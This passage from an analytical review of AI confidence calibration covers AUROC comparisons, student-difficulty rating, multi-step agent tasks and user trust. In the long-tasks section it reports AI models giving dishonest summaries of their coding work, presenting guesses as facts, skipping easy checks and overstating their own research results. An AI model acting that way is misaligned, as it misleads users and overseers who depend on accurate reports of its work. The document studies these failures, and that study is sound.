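| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-5.5 has no AUROC because it made no errors to compare with its right answers. The three highest scores are each based on four to six errors. GPT-5 made six, and its score is in effect the average, across those errors, of the share of right answers that had higher confidence. If it had made a seventh error with more confidence than it gave any right answer, its score would have fallen from 0.919 to about 0.79, which is GPT-4.1-mini's score.

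Even six errors may overstate the evidence, because a model that misreads a case in one prompt format will often misread it in the others, so GPT-5's errors could come from only two cases. The order of the top three models therefore means very little. GPT-5-nano's lower score is better supported, but even treating its 108 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.75. Nazzal's conclusion that stronger models don't necessarily discriminate better may be true, but these data can't establish it.

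The detailed results for GPT-4.1-nano are more useful. In this analysis, the model made seven errors, with an accuracy of 93.5% and an AUROC of 0.876. Its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident on average, unlike most of the tuned models in the before-and-after comparisons. The gap between its accuracy and average confidence equals its ECE of 0.151. But five of the seven errors were among the nine choices where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs of depression. On those nine, the model was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. The overall ECE doesn't distinguish this overconfidence on hard cases from the underconfidence on easy ones.

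Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had almost no effect. The model also reported needing more information in all 27 choices that had no right answer. It seems to have detected missing information much better than conflicting information, which caused most of its errors.

Nazzal also tested whether confidence reflected more than the features of the case. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, its quality and the prompt format, confidence was still 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. However, the adjustment treated these features separately and did not include the combination that produced most of the errors. The remaining 5 points could partly reflect lower confidence on all cases with that combination, whether the answers were right or wrong. Among those cases, confidence averaged 76% on the four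 right answers and 70% on the five wrong ones, but nine answers are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

Tests like this become less informative as models improve. At an error rate of 2%, a test needs 5,000 questions to collect 100 errors. Researchers can write harder questions instead, as Nazzal recommends for GPT-5.5, but the resulting AUROC describes confidence on hard questions and may not hold for the ones people usually ask.

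### Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bleaker result from tests of 21 models on over 4,000 exam questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. In one run, each model was given the correct answer to each question and rated how hard the question was for students. In another, it answered the questions itself. The researchers then calculated how often a model had rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right.

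The average AUROC over all models and exams was 0.56, and most models averaged between 0.50 and 0.60. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.67, with 0.73 on the Cambridge test but only 0.60 on medicine and mathematics. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness" and conclude that models cannot predict their own limitations.

The task doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it asked how hard the questions were for students, not for the model. Students and models find different questions hard. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Even perfect ratings of difficulty for students would have been only loosely related to a model's own errors.

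Showing a model the correct answer also removes much of the evidence that its confidence is normally based on. A model that would have been uncertain between two drugs can show little uncertainty once it has been given the right one.

GPT-5's difficulty ratings may partly reflect how hard it found the questions itself, as well as how hard they are for students. Its ratings matched students' difficulty less well than GPT-4.1's, with an average rank correlation of 0.34 against 0.44, but they predicted its own errors better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.57. GPT-5 made only about 32 errors on the SAT reading questions and 36 on the medical ones, so the AUROCs for single exams are imprecise.

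### Long tasks

Unlike a short answer, which is right or wrong as a whole, an agent's work on a long task can fail at any step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that overconfident mistakes pass directly into later steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the model's confidence in each step is 98%, the implied probability of success is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Overconfidence of 3 points per step therefore becomes 31 points for the task. Good confidence estimates for single answers are not enough for an agent. A rule that stops the agent when its confidence in a step falls below 90% would not help in this example, because its confidence is always 98%.

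Most of the evidence on long tasks describes what models wrote about their work and includes no numerical measure of confidence. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5. Recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that average token probability was a poor guide to failing code. In programming, running a test is often a better way to find an error than asking a model how confident it is, so the skipped checks matter as much as the unmarked guesses.

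Training can probably have a large effect on how honestly a model summarises its work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's tests found dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for the new model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't measure error detection, because a model could report every problem it had noticed and still miss mistakes in its code.

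Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic uses "calibrated" informally here, since nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes.

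The research group Epoch AI found similar problems. In October 2026 it reported that models overstated the results in write-ups of their own research. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in short answers. The cause may differ, however, because the human and model work differed in content, and a model might have missed what made the human version better.

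### How users read confidence

A model's good internal estimate of its confidence helps users only if it reaches them. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, people who read language models' answers with the usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence thus contained useful information that their usual explanations did not convey.

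Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. Hedging every answer would not help, because readers still wouldn't know which ones to check.

When lawyers don't check a model's citations, fabricated ones can end up in court filings. Voss writes that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The rise may have occurred because more lawyers used AI and because opponents and judges looked harder for fabrications, so it doesn't show that models had become worse at flagging such errors.

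### Tuning in finished products

Differences between released models are poor evidence about the effect of tuning. arrowtsx.dev attributes DeepSeek V4 Pro's high hallucination rate to its size, 1.6 trillion parameters compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2. But the two models come from different developers and also differ in training data and tuning. Either could explain a 66-point difference, and so could one developer rewarding refusals more generously.

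Differences between successive models from one company are also hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains over Google's earlier ones partly to fewer hallucinations. The new model may hallucinate less because it knows more, because it is better at recognising what it doesn't know, or because it declines to answer at confidence levels where earlier models would have answered. Only the second is an improvement in error detection. A company can also change a product's behaviour without tuning the model, for example by giving it a search tool, more time to reason or a hidden instruction to admit uncertainty.

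Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart for the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the base models or intermediate versions. The developers could run the same questions through each version, with the same prompt and no tools, and publish the AUROC alongside the calibration error. OpenAI published part of this comparison in its calibration plots for GPT-4.
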